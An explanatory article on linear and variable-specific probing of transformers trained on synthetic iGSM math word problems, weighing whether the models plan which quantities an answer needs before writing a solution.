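# Probing transformers for planning in synthetic math problems: which quantities the answer needs, and in what order

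## The problems, the models and the question

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Probing is a method for finding out what information the model holds as it does this. Researchers record the vectors the model computes while processing a text, then train a small classifier to recover some property of the text from those vectors. Since 2024 they have probed small models trained from scratch on computer-generated math word problems to find out whether a model works out the steps of a solution, and their order, before it writes the first one.

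The research starts from an observation by Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Physics of Language Models*. Their problems, called iGSM, describe a number of quantities, but the answer often requires only some of them. The trained models almost always write minimal solutions, which compute only the required quantities. This is puzzling because each sentence of a solution opens with the name of the quantity it computes, so the model has to choose a quantity before writing anything about it. A person would typically start at the question, trace back which quantities the answer depends on, and note them on scratch paper. The training solutions contain no such scratch work, so something in the model's internal computation has to separate the steps to write from the steps to leave out.

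The model could in principle make this separation afresh at every sentence rather than in advance. Ye and colleagues hold that it plans ahead, and the probes are their main evidence. Most readers will find the version of *Physics of Language Models* in the proceedings of ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025). That version is an extended abstract without the probing results. It refers readers to the full paper, which is the text the conference reviewed.

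### Hidden states and linear probes

The models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions into each vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. The main model of Ye and colleagues has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a problem of 300 tokens gives 3,600 hidden states. Because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, the hidden state at the last word of a description can depend on the whole description, but not on a question that comes after it.

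At each position, the model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text, which consists of problems with their solutions. The only explicit sign of which quantities are required is which ones the example solutions include, since no quantity is labeled as required or superfluous. To solve a new problem, the model receives the description and the question, then generates the solution one token at a time, appending each token to the text before producing the next.

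A linear probe tests whether a linear classifier can read a given property from a model's hidden state. The researcher freezes the model, collects hidden states *h* from many labeled texts, and trains the classifier on them. For a yes-or-no property, the classifier computes *w·h + b*, where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h* and *b* is a constant, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. For a property with more than two values, the usual form is softmax(*Wh + b*), as in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of planning in language models. The matrix *W* has one row per value, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probe is judged by its accuracy on texts it was not trained on. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) treats this accuracy as a proxy for whether the information is "linearly or simply recoverable". High accuracy does not show whether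 the model uses the information.

A plain linear probe is also not quite enough for these problems, because it has no input for a quantity's name. The probe must test whether the answer requires a particular named quantity, and there are about 100,000 possible names. Ye and colleagues therefore devised a variable-specific probe, which appends the name to the text before reading the model's activations.

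### How the generator builds a problem

iGSM is based on GSM8K, a widely used collection of some 8,500 grade-school word problems. Ye and colleagues did not use GSM8K itself because its training set is too small to train a model from scratch, and a model already trained on internet text may have been trained on the test problems too. Generating new problems avoids both difficulties. The generator also records everything each quantity depends on, and this record supplies the correct labels for the probes.

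The program starts from one of four hierarchies, each with four levels. In one, schools contain classrooms, which contain backpacks, which contain stationery; another runs from ecosystems down to cells. Each level has about 100 items to choose from. For each problem, the program picks two to four adjacent levels, takes two to four items from each, and links items to items one level down. Each link is a *stated quantity*, such as the number of School Daypacks in each Film Studio. One sentence of the problem defines it as either a number or a formula over other quantities. A formula has at most four inputs, including a random number.

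The hierarchy also implies quantities that no sentence defines, called *derived totals*. One example is the total number of backpacks in each Film Studio. To compute it, the model has to add up the types, so it must know that School Daypacks and Messenger Backpacks are both backpacks. The problems don't include this fact, so the model can learn it only by seeing many of them. Totals that span two levels also involve products. The number of backpacks in a school is the number of classrooms of each type times the number of backpacks in each classroom of that type, summed over the types.

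All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. Every value is a whole number from 0 to 22. Ye and colleagues chose this so that mistakes would come from the reasoning rather than from calculations with large numbers.

A problem's *dependency graph* has an arrow from one quantity to another whenever the first is used to compute the second, and it contains no cycles. The *query* is the quantity to be found. A quantity is *necessary* if it is the query or if the query depends on it, directly or through other quantities. The difficulty measure, *op*, is the number of arithmetic operations in the shortest solution, where a plain assignment counts as one operation.

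The generator does not draw a graph and then pick a question at random. It builds the necessary part first:

- It chooses derived totals, with a preference for those that span more levels, together with everything they rest on, and then adds some stated quantities.
- It picks the query and works backwards from it. One at a time it places the other quantities in front of those already placed, and adds arrows where it must so that each one contributes to the query.
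- It adds further arrows until op has exactly the intended value.

A separate procedure then adds the remaining stated quantities, which are the unneeded ones. With probability one half, an unneeded quantity draws its inputs only from the random number generator or from other unneeded quantities unconnected to the necessary part. Otherwise it may draw on anything already in the graph, including the query. The procedure makes this random choice because unneeded quantities would otherwise mostly come last in any order of computation. The two procedures also use different rules for the number of inputs. Necessary and unneeded quantities may therefore differ statistically in the description, before any question appears, and a probe could detect these differences.

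Once the graph is complete, the program writes one sentence per stated quantity and shuffles the sentences. The question comes after this description in the *problem-first* format and before it in the *question-first* format. The solution lists only the necessary quantities, each after everything it depends on. Its sentences have the form "Define [name] as X; so X = ...", where X is a random letter. Longer formulas are split into operations on two numbers.

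Ye and colleagues also test on *re-asked problems*, which do not appear in the training data. The program generates a complete problem, then replaces its question with one about another quantity, chosen at random. The description stays the same but the set of necessary quantities changes, so the text is no longer built around the question.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has objected to nearly everything about this dataset. In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), Davis calls the problems gibberish and points out that all their sentences follow one template. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so seven children with 20 cookies each would have 2 cookies in total. Ye and colleagues count at least 7 billion solution templates for problems with 15 operations and present this as diversity, but Davis replies that the figure amounts to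 fewer than four choices per operation. These objections are a convincing argument against drawing conclusions about real word problems, and Ye and colleagues themselves decline to apply their findings directly to models like GPT-4. The objections are weaker against the probing experiments, which require a correct label for every quantity in every problem. Ordinary collections of word problems do not come with such labels. Davis would not have objected to a paper presented as a study of transformers on systems of arithmetic constraints modulo 23, and that is a fair description for the purpose of probing.

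### A worked example

Ye and colleagues illustrate the data with a small problem that also makes the probes easier to follow. It has six sentences and ends with the question "How many Backpack does Central High have?" The table lists the problem's eight quantities under short names, with the first six in the order of the solution.

| Short name | Quantity | Definition | Value | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
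| Dance Daypack | Dance Studio's School Daypack | 17 | 17 | yes |
| Film Messenger | Film Studio's Messenger Backpack | 13 | 13 | yes |
| Central Film | Central High's Film Studio | Dance Daypack + Film Messenger | 7 | yes |
| Film Daypack | Film Studio's School Daypack | 12 + Film Messenger + Central Film | 9 | yes |
| Film Backpack | Film Studio's Backpack (derived total) | Film Daypack + Film Messenger | 22 | yes |
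| Central Backpack | Central High's Backpack (derived total, the query) | Central Film × Film Backpack | 16 | yes |
| Riverview Film | Riverview High's Film Studio | 5 × (Film Backpack + Dance Daypack) | 11 | no |
| Riverview Dance | Riverview High's Dance Studio | Film Backpack + Film Messenger + Film Daypack + Central Backpack | 14 | no |

Central Backpack is a single product because Film Studios are the only classrooms in Central High. The solution computes six values in the order 17, 13, 7, 9, 22, 16. This takes seven operations because Film Daypack requires two additions. The values 11 and 14 also follow from the definitions, but the solution never computes them.

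Dependence can be indirect. Central Backpack depends on Dance Daypack through Central Film, although no sentence in the problem mentions both. Recognizing that Dance Daypack is necessary requires chaining several facts, one of which comes from the hierarchy and does not appear in the text.

A quantity is *ready* if the solution has already computed everything it depends on. At the start, Dance Daypack and Film Messenger are ready, and either may come first. After that, there is no choice of order until Film Backpack has been computed, when both Central Backpack and Riverview Film are ready. A procedure that computes whatever it can has no reason to prefer either one, but a minimal solution must compute Central Backpack, which is the query, and then stop. Riverview Dance depends on the query, so it becomes ready only afterward. The query is therefore the last necessary quantity, though the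 graph can contain others that depend on it.

Changing the question can change which quantities are necessary, even when the description stays the same. If the question is about Riverview Film, Riverview Film becomes necessary and Central Backpack no longer is, while the other five necessary quantities stay the same. If it is about Central Film, only three quantities are necessary.

### Training and accuracy

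The main model has the same architecture as GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019, except that it uses rotary position embeddings instead of absolute ones. Rotary embeddings make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. The model has about 124 million weights, which all start training at random values.

The data come in two families, medium and hard. Medium problems have up to 20 stated quantities, and the model trains on those with op up to 15. Hard problems have up to 28 stated quantities, and the model trains on those with op up to 21. Short problems are more common within these limits because the program draws two random numbers and uses the smaller one as op. The program generates problems throughout training, which on the medium data lasts 100,000 steps with 512 windows of 768 tokens each, or roughly 39 billion tokens. The test problems use solution templates that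 are excluded from the training data, where a template is a solution with its numbers and names removed. The model therefore can't succeed on the tests by memorizing templates.

Ye and colleagues use 4,096 problems for each level of difficulty and count a solution as correct only if a checking program accepts every step. In the problem-first format, the medium model solves 99.1% of problems at op 15, the longest in training, and 76.8% at op 23, the longest tested. The hard model solves 99.4% at op 21 and 82.8% at op 32, also the longest tested. The question-first results are similar. On re-asked problems, generated at op 20 and op 28, both models score between 91% and 92% in the problem-first format.

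Davis argues that the result for longer problems is unimpressive because the test problems differ from the training problems only in their number of sentences. Ye and colleagues partly answer this in the 2025 version. They say the test texts are about as long in tokens as the training texts, so the added difficulty lies in the number of reasoning steps.

An attempt to repeat the training raises a more serious doubt about the longer problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) followed the medium recipe and applied the same criterion, that the answer must be correct and every step valid.

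| Accuracy on medium problems (%) | op 15 | op 20 | op 21 | op 22 | op 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 99.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 76.8 |
| Puduppully and colleagues | 98.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Puduppully and colleagues, training twice as long | 99.6 | 83.9 | 73.6 | 57.3 | 41.3 |

The two groups' results agree at op 15. At op 23, the retrained model reaches about half the original model's accuracy, and longer training hardly helps. Chance may explain some of the gap, since two runs of the same recipe differed by more than ten points at op 23 even when only the final answer counted. But chance is unlikely to explain all 37 points, and the cause remains unknown. Probe results on problems of trained length therefore apply to a kind of model that others can reproduce. On the longest problems, the model of Ye and colleagues may be unusually accurate for a model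 trained this way.

Both studies, however, find that most correct solutions are minimal, meaning they compute no unneeded quantities. In the original experiments, the average number of unneeded quantities in a correct solution rounds to zero at nearly every level of difficulty, and rises to between 0.01 and 0.44 on re-asked problems. Puduppully and colleagues find that 99.9% of their model's solutions are minimal at op 15 and 93.8% at op 23.

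They also counted the stated quantities that the query does not need. Problems at op 15 have 2.7 of these on average, but 38% have none. That share rises to 50% at op 20 and 60% at op 23, as one would expect when solutions get longer while the number of stated quantities may not exceed 20. On problems with no unneeded quantities, a model that computed every stated quantity would have scored just as well for minimality.

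## Probes that ask about a named quantity

The simplest way to probe a property of named quantities would be to train a separate linear probe for each name, but this works only when there are few names. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, could do this because their texts contain only 100 different objects. iGSM has 100,000 or so names, so each name's probe would have almost no examples to learn from, and nothing learned about one name would carry over to another. In the variable-specific probe of Ye and colleagues, which they call V-probing, the name is part of the input, so a single probe per property works for all names.

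### How the probe reads a property

A reading takes four steps:

1. The researcher cuts the text at the position of interest, for instance after the question and before the solution.
2. The researcher appends a marker START, the name of the quantity and a marker END.
3. The frozen model processes the whole text. The name runs through all the layers like any other words.
4. A linear classifier takes the last layer's hidden state at END and outputs the property.

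To test whether Dance Daypack is necessary in the running example, the model receives the six sentences of the description and then this string:

> How many Backpack does Central High have? START Dance Studio's School Daypack END

The correct output is "true". Where a property concerns two quantities, both names go between START and END, with a marker MID between them.

The model never met these markers in training, so it has no useful vectors for them. Ye and colleagues solve this with a small trainable change to the input embeddings, the table that gives each token its vector before the first layer. For a cut text *x* and a name *A*, the probe computes

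*h* = *F*(*x*, START, *A*, END; *E + PQ*)

prediction = softmax(*Wh + b*)

Here *F* is the frozen layers and returns the last layer's state at END. *E* is the model's embedding table, with 768 numbers per token. *P* has 8 numbers per token and *Q* has 8 rows of 768 numbers, so *PQ* can shift the tokens' vectors only along eight shared directions (a "rank-8" update). Training adjusts only *P*, *Q*, *W* and *b*. If *P* covers GPT-2's full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the update has about 408,000 numbers, or about 0.33% of the model's size.

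Ye and colleagues call the method nearly linear, which is true only of the parts they train. The twelve frozen layers between the update and the classifier are far from linear, and they run again for each name. The update also applies to the whole embedding layer, so it can shift the vectors of the problem's own words, and the hidden states during probing may differ somewhat from those during normal generation.

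### The six properties

The table defines the six properties, and its last column gives the correct reading for A = Riverview Film. For properties that depend on the point reached in the solution, the reading applies just after the solution computes Film Backpack, its fifth quantity.

| Property | Meaning | Where the probe reads it | Riverview Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| nece(A) | A is necessary: it is the query, or the query depends on it | after the description and the question, before the solution | false |
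| dep(A, B) | A depends on B, directly or through other quantities | after the description; in the problem-first format, this is before the question | true for B = Dance Daypack |
| known(A) | the solution has already computed A | before the first sentence of the solution and after each sentence | false |
| value(A) | the value of A from 0 to 22, or the code 23 if the solution has not computed A yet | as for known | 23 |
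| can_next(A) | A is ready: the solution has computed everything A depends on | as for known | true |
| nece_next(A) | A is both ready and necessary | as for known | false |

The properties differ in how much work they take to compute. For known, a model only has to check whether the solution so far contains a sentence that defines A, and for value, it has to find the number at the end of that sentence. Readiness requires finding A's definition in the problem and checking each of its inputs. Only dep and nece require following chains of dependencies that no single sentence states. Since nece(A) is true exactly when A is the query or dep(query, A) is true, a model that can compute dep for every pair can also compute nece once it has the question.

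### Training and baselines

The probe's examples come from the same generator as the model's training data. For each problem and each property, the program samples at most ten combinations of quantity and position, and every quantity in the dependency graph is equally likely to be chosen. The probe's test problems, like the model's, use solution templates that do not occur in training.

Training the probe takes 100,000 steps, with 256 examples per step on medium problems and 128 on hard ones, for totals of 25.6 million and 12.8 million labeled examples. In a companion paper on learning from mistakes, Ye and colleagues calculate that the probe processes 50% as many tokens as the model did in training on medium problems and 25% as many on hard ones, which they concede is a lot. For that paper they also built a second version of the can_next probe, which has more trainable weights but uses only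 128,000 examples, which contain 0.25% as many tokens as the model's training data.

With so many examples, a probe might learn the task by itself. To rule this out, Ye and colleagues train the same kind of probe on a transformer with random weights. If the probe is much more accurate on the trained model, they conclude that the signal comes from that model's weights and not from the training of the probe. They report such a difference for all six properties, except on the hardest of the longer problems. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) applies V-probing to large language models with a rank-4 update. It supports the same conclusion by arguing from information theory that the added weights alone lack the capacity to solve sufficiently complex tasks.

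A simpler reason raw accuracy can mislead is that most labels are "false". A probe that always outputs "false" scores 83% on dep and 92% on nece_next. For dep, at most half of all ordered pairs can be true, because the graph has no cycles and so A and B can't depend on each other. For nece_next, the running example has six solution sentences and eight quantities, which gives 48 combinations if the probe reads before each sentence. Two quantities are ready and necessary at the start and one at each later point, so only 7 of the 48 labels are true. Ye and colleagues therefore also report accuracy separately for true and false labels on these two properties. Those are the figures to use, since a probe that always outputs "false" gets every true label wrong.

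### When does the model compute the property?

Suppose the probe reads nece correctly for nearly every quantity, whether its value is true or false. The model may have planned, working out the necessary quantities by the end of the question, so that it only has to look up a stored result when the name is appended. Or it may have had no plan, and worked out whether the quantity is necessary only after the name was appended. This second explanation is possible because the appended tokens can attend to every word of the problem and the question in all twelve layers, and END passes through as many layers as the last word of the question.

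Comparing the trained model with a random one does not separate these possibilities, because a random transformer can neither store the result nor compute it on demand. The comparison shows that the trained weights matter, but not when they compute the result. The capacity argument in *Reasoning as State Transition* has the same limit, because it concerns the added weights, while the frozen weights do the computing in either case.

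This kind of probe may also pass the random-model test too easily. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, studied a close relative of V-probing. They append the word of interest to a sentence, let a frozen GPT-2 process both, and train only a prefix of artificial tokens that steers the model towards the task. On parts of speech, the trained model reaches 94% and a random one 13%, which is barely better than always guessing the most common category. Li and colleagues then gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which GPT-2 can't have learned anywhere. The trained model still reached 74%, and the random one 8%, so a large gap appeared even for a property that the trained model did not hold. They suggest that trainable prefixes can steer a trained network on the fly, while the noise in a random network hinders such learning.

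The parallel is not exact, because a probe can memorize a list of words and their random categories, but whether a quantity is necessary changes with the question, so there is no comparable list to memorize. The methods also differ, since one uses a prefix of 200 artificial tokens and the other a rank-8 update. The random-model test is stricter for ordinary probes, which read a hidden state and send nothing new through the network. In the same experiments, a linear classifier reached 39% on the states of the random GPT-2. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), which studies a transformer that extracts digits of numbers, also found some quantities highly decodable before any training.

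The objection is more damaging for some properties than for others. For known and value, the answer is in the text, and the model has to look it up anyway whenever a formula uses an earlier result. Accurate readings show little more than that the model can do this when the probe supplies the name. Readiness takes a few more lookups. For nece and dep, working out the answer on demand would itself be impressive, because the model would have to trace a chain of dependencies after reading the name and before the last layer at END.

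A good argument supports Ye and colleagues here. In the training solutions, every name after the word "Define" belongs to a necessary quantity, so training doesn't reward the model for computing whether a quantity is necessary after reading its name. The model has to compute this earlier, when it chooses the first word of the name. If a probe can still read necessity as soon as the name is given, a natural explanation is that the model had already stored the result.

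A stored list of necessary quantities is not the only possible explanation for the probe's accuracy. *Represented Is Not Computed* points out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so an operation that is useful in one place can also run where it has no use. The operations that help to choose a name after "Define" are also available at START and END, and with millions of labeled examples, the probe can find input vectors that trigger them. Choosing the first name also requires only one quantity that is ready and necessary, not the full list that the nece probe tests for. A stored list is plausible, but accurate readings alone do not establish it. They do show that the trained network can determine necessity without writing any intermediate steps.

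A model might store a result without using it in what it writes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that researchers can decode from information that later computation uses. It cites human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorize it. Testing whether the model uses a result requires intervening on its hidden states.

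### Designs that would separate the two

The most direct test would drop the appended name. A probe would read the hidden state at the last word of the question and predict, for all quantities at once, whether each is necessary. Because the names vary, each output could correspond to a sentence in the text, with the first output for the quantity that the first sentence defines, the second for the second sentence, and so on. Derived totals would need some other label, since no sentence defines them.

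Alternatively, the probe could still take the name as an input without feeding it to the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a bilinear probe to detect grammatical links between words, and the same form would suit quantities. It computes a score *aᵀMq*, where *q* is the hidden state at the end of the question, *a* is the state at A's definition in the description, and *M* is a trained matrix. In the problem-first format, *a* can't contain anything about the question, because the question comes later. However, if *a* encoded which quantities depend on A and *q* encoded which quantity is the query, *M* could match the two even if the model had never done so.

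Another approach keeps V-probing but lets the appended tokens (START, the name and END) attend only to one another and to the last word of the question. If a probe trained under this restriction still succeeded, the hidden state at that word would have to contain the necessary quantities in some form. Researchers could then allow attention to more positions, one by one, to find out where the information lies. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model was not trained with this restriction and may spread the information over many positions.

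No one appears to have run either test on models trained on iGSM. Studies of other models have used probes that read existing positions, without appended text. For instance, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) maps hidden states from written-out reasoning to signals about what comes later. Tang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the present question, using large pretrained language models and texts about boxes. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes changes, such as moving an apple from one box to another. It ends with an incomplete sentence, such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to continue.

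Tang and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on the hidden state at that final "the". The first kind predicts which box each object is in, whichever box the sentence mentions. The second predicts only whether the object is in the mentioned box. In CodeLlama-13B, the first kind stays below 30% accuracy on objects that occur in the text, where chance is about 12%. The second comes close to 90%, where chance is about 50%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts when the text makes clear which box matters, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

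This bears on V-probing, because naming a box at the end of a text is much like appending the name of a quantity. Someone who tried each box could get accurate readings for all seven and infer that the model had held all their contents beforehand, but the other probes contradict that inference. The result does not settle the matter for iGSM, because CodeLlama did not learn from millions of box problems and the continuation never requires the contents of the other boxes, whereas a minimal solution requires the model to select among many quantities before it names one. Tang and colleagues also suspect that their texts discourage the model from keeping a running record, because the texts name every object explicitly. Still, the experiment shows that a trained transformer may compute a value only when it is asked for, and that a probe that supplies the name can't detect this.

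### Control tasks and conditional probing

Researchers disputed the meaning of probe accuracy well before V-probing. Hewitt and Liang asked how much of it comes from the probe's own learning. Their control task keeps the inputs and possible outputs of the original task but assigns each distinct word a random output, which a probe can only memorize. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the original task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the hidden states of ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers, a linear probe labels parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and reaches 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reaches 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Training on fewer examples also raised selectivity for parts of speech, which is a reason to prefer the smaller version of the can_next probe.

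Ye and colleagues report no control task. The obvious one would assign each name a random "true" or "false" and measure how many of these labels the rank-8 update can memorize. This would be useful to know, but memorized names are a minor danger, because the same quantity can be necessary in one problem and superfluous in the next. Regularities in the data are a greater danger. For example, "known" is false for every quantity at the start of a solution and true for many later on, so a probe could do fairly well from the position alone.

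*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from written-out reasoning leads to the correct answer when inserted into another run of the model. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only which positions succeed most often. All 50 of the main probes beat this control. For iGSM, one could similarly shuffle the labels among quantities probed after the same number of solution sentences.

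Conditional probing offers a more general remedy. As explained by Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, it measures what a hidden state *R* adds to a baseline *B*:

Perf([*R*; *B*]) − Perf(*B*)

Perf is the performance of the best probe of a chosen kind, and [*R*; *B*] means that the probe receives both *R* and *B*. In iGSM, *B* could record whether the quantity is stated or derived, how many inputs its definition has and how many other sentences mention it. The generator uses different rules for the necessary part of a problem than for the rest, so these features may well predict necessity to some degree. The difference would show how much the hidden state contributes beyond them. But if the hidden state comes from END and the name has already passed through the network, neither this measure nor a control task would show when the model did the computation.

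The timing would matter less to Hewitt, who holds that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict", whether or not the system uses the information. V-probing meets that standard, since predicting whether a quantity is necessary is far easier with the trained network's help than from the text alone. Calling the result a plan is a stronger claim, because a plan has to exist before the steps it guides.

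### Mutual information instead of probes

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Hewitt explains why it does not measure what a network has computed, though it seems a natural replacement for probe accuracy. In iGSM, the text of a problem already determines which quantities are necessary, and processing the text can't add information about them. The hidden states can therefore never contain more mutual information about necessity than the raw text does, no matter what the network has computed. Hewitt instead recommends *usable information*, which counts only what a limited family of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract.

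*Internal Planning in Language Models* returns to mutual information in a different role. It compares the model's hidden states with one another, so it needs neither labels nor appended names. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, reduces all the hidden states of a prompt to one of 256 codes. Another reduces the final-layer state at a later token to one of 64. Counting how often the codes occur together then gives

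*I*(*Z*; *Z′*) = Σ *p*(*z*, *z′*) log [ *p*(*z*, *z′*) / (*p*(*z*) *p*(*z′*)) ]

where *Z* is the code for the prompt and *Z′* the code for the later state. A high value for distant tokens would suggest that the model prepared for them early.

Mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens on sentences from an artificial grammar, but stayed high when the model had to find a path through a graph. On short paths, the prompt's code was more informative about the second intermediate point than about the first. The study also compared alternative correct paths, which the model did not write, with decoys that never reach the goal. For models trained in the usual way, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct alternative as with the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones.

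*Internal Planning in Language Models* argues against probes partly because their error depends on how variable the target is. A probe predicts a constant perfectly, although a constant shares no information with anything. V-probing already accounts for this by comparing the probe with always answering "false". Timing is a harder problem to avoid. A prompt that lists the connections of a graph determines which paths are correct, so the prompt's code can be informative about a later step even if the model works out that step only when it gets there. The study does not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning and draws only relative comparisons within each experiment. Its tasks also don't include iGSM, where the codes would be too coarse to replace V-probing. One of 256 codes carries at most 8 bits, while a record of which of 15 quantities are necessary can take up to 15.

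## Does the model know which quantities are needed before its first step?

The case for planning involves three claims: that the trained model writes minimal solutions, that a probe can read from its hidden states which quantities are necessary before the first step is written, and that the model selected those quantities because the question requires them. Only the last claim amounts to planning. The first two could be true without it if something in the description marked the necessary quantities regardless of the question.

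The argument of Ye and colleagues runs from minimal solutions to planning in four steps:

1. On new problems, the model's correct solutions contain almost no unneeded quantities.
2. A minimal solution has a sentence for a quantity exactly when that quantity is necessary, so the model must at some point separate necessary quantities from unneeded ones.
3. The nece probe is right about nearly every quantity before the solution begins, so the model has finished separating them by then.
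4. The question determines which quantities are necessary, so the model must have used the question to find them.

Ye and colleagues argue for the first three steps and assume the last. The question determines, by definition, which quantities are necessary. But a model might still guess them without seeing the question, because the generator builds each description around one particular question.

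### What minimal solutions require

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways of reaching a correct answer: computing everything possible until the answer turns up ("level 0"), and computing only what the answer requires ("level 1"). If a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2 and asks for Y, a level-1 solution skips E. The trained model is close to level 1, because its correct solutions contain almost no unneeded quantities. Even on re-asked problems in the problem-first format, the medium model computes at most 0.14 unneeded quantities per solution, and only the hard model reaches 0.44, at op 32.

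Davis rejects nearly every other conclusion of the paper but accepts this one, and goes further: a model, in Davis's view, could not reliably write the shortest solutions unless it had computed the entire solution beforehand. If so, the probing result simply follows from the fact that the model writes the shortest solutions.

This inference is too strong. A model that chose one necessary quantity that was ready to compute before each sentence would write minimal solutions without ever holding the full set of necessary quantities. It would still need to do some work before the first sentence, following dependencies from the query down to a quantity that depends on nothing else. In their ICLR slides, Ye and colleagues draw only the safer conclusion from the minimal solutions that some processing must precede the first sentence.

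Even the safer claim depends on there being unneeded quantities that the model could pick by mistake. In the running example, a model that picked one of the two ready quantities at random would start correctly. Puduppully and colleagues found many problems with no unneeded stated quantities, where the model can't make this mistake at any step. When these problems are excluded, more than 99% of the retrained model's solutions at op 15 are still minimal. At op 23, the share falls from 93.8% to about 85%, assuming that every non-minimal solution comes from a problem with unneeded quantities.

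Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether the model still leaves out unneeded quantities when problems contain many more of them. They widened the problems to four levels with four items each and up to 48 stated quantities, compared with at most 20 in training. At op 10, a typical widened problem has 11 sentences that the question does not need. The model answered all of these problems correctly, and only 0.4% of its solutions contained an unneeded quantity. At op 20, it answered 67.6% correctly, and 1.3% of those solutions contained one. So the model leaves out unneeded quantities even when a problem contains many of them.

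### What the probe reads before the first step

The table gives the accuracy of the nece probe over all quantities, as Ye and colleagues measured it.

| Accuracy of nece (%) | Medium, op 15 | Medium, op 20 | Medium, op 23 | Hard, op 21 | Hard, op 28 | Hard, op 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-first | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 95.5 |
| Problem-first, re-asked | 93.4 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 92.0 |
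| Question-first | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Question-first, re-asked | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 97.2 |

On ordinary problems of the lengths used in training, the probe is almost always right. On longer problems in the problem-first format, its accuracy falls steadily, to about 95% on the longest ones.

That 95% is less impressive than it looks, because most nece labels on long problems are "true". The labels of dep and nece_next are also unbalanced, but most of those are "false". When a problem has no unneeded stated quantities, the generator adds nothing to the necessary part, so every quantity in the graph is necessary. Such problems become more common as op grows, and a probe that always outputs "true" makes no mistakes on them.

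The two examples that Ye and colleagues print in full give a rough baseline for all medium problems. One has 6 necessary quantities at op 7, and the other has 18 at op 21. At that ratio, a problem has about 13 necessary quantities at op 15 and 20 at op 23. Puduppully and colleagues report an average of 2.7 unneeded stated quantities at op 15 and 1.4 at op 23. Allowing for some unneeded derived totals as well, always answering "true" would score about 80% at op 15 and 90% at op 23. The probe's 99.8% at op 15 is far above this baseline, but its 94.7% at op 23 is only a modest improvement. This estimate fits the exception that Ye and colleagues make for the hardest of the longer problems. In the question-first format, which has the same baseline, the probe still reaches 99.2% at op 23.

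Comparing the two formats also gives a reason to doubt that the model relies on a complete list made in advance. At op 23, the problem-first probe misclassifies 5.3% of quantities, and the question-first probe misclassifies 0.8%. If each model followed a list fixed before the first step, the problem-first model should write noticeably worse solutions. But Ye and colleagues report that it solves 76.8% of these problems, against 78.2% for the question-first model, and the correct solutions of both contain practically no unneeded quantities. The comparison is imperfect because the models were trained separately and many of their failures may have other causes, such as computing a quantity before it is ready. Still, the problem-first model may well determine some of the necessary quantities only while it writes the solution.

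A 12-layer network can probably do much of this work without writing anything. Puduppully and colleagues trained the same architecture to output only the answer, without a solution first. This model answers at least 94% of problems correctly at each level up to seven operations, 58% at ten and 25% at fifteen, where always answering 0 would score about 15%. To solve these problems, it has to both follow the dependencies and do the arithmetic. Finding the necessary quantities takes no arithmetic, so a model may manage it on longer problems. Readings of nece from individual layers, described in a later section, are consistent with this.

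### Could a model find them without the question?

In the generator, every necessary quantity except the query feeds into another necessary quantity. Many unneeded quantities feed into nothing, because a separate procedure adds them afterward. A crude rule could therefore label a quantity necessary if it feeds into any other quantity. In the running example, only Riverview Film and Riverview Dance feed into nothing, so the rule classifies all eight quantities correctly without using the question. It would often fail on other problems, since unneeded quantities can feed into one another. But a trained network could combine several such regularities, including differences in how many inputs the two procedures give each quantity. This possibility is an inference from the generator's design, and the probe results on ordinary problems can't rule it out.

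Re-asked problems can partly show whether the probe's answers depend on the question. Suppose the running example asks about Central Film instead. The crude rule still labels six quantities necessary, though only three are, so it gets five of eight right. Any method that ignores the question has this weakness. In the experiments of Puduppully and colleagues, a typical medium problem generated at op 20 has one unneeded stated quantity under its original question and between two and nine after re-asking. A probe that read only what the original question required would usually be wrong about the additional ones. The actual probe is wrong about 5% of quantities at this level, or roughly one in a problem with 20. Most of what the probe reads must therefore depend on the question.

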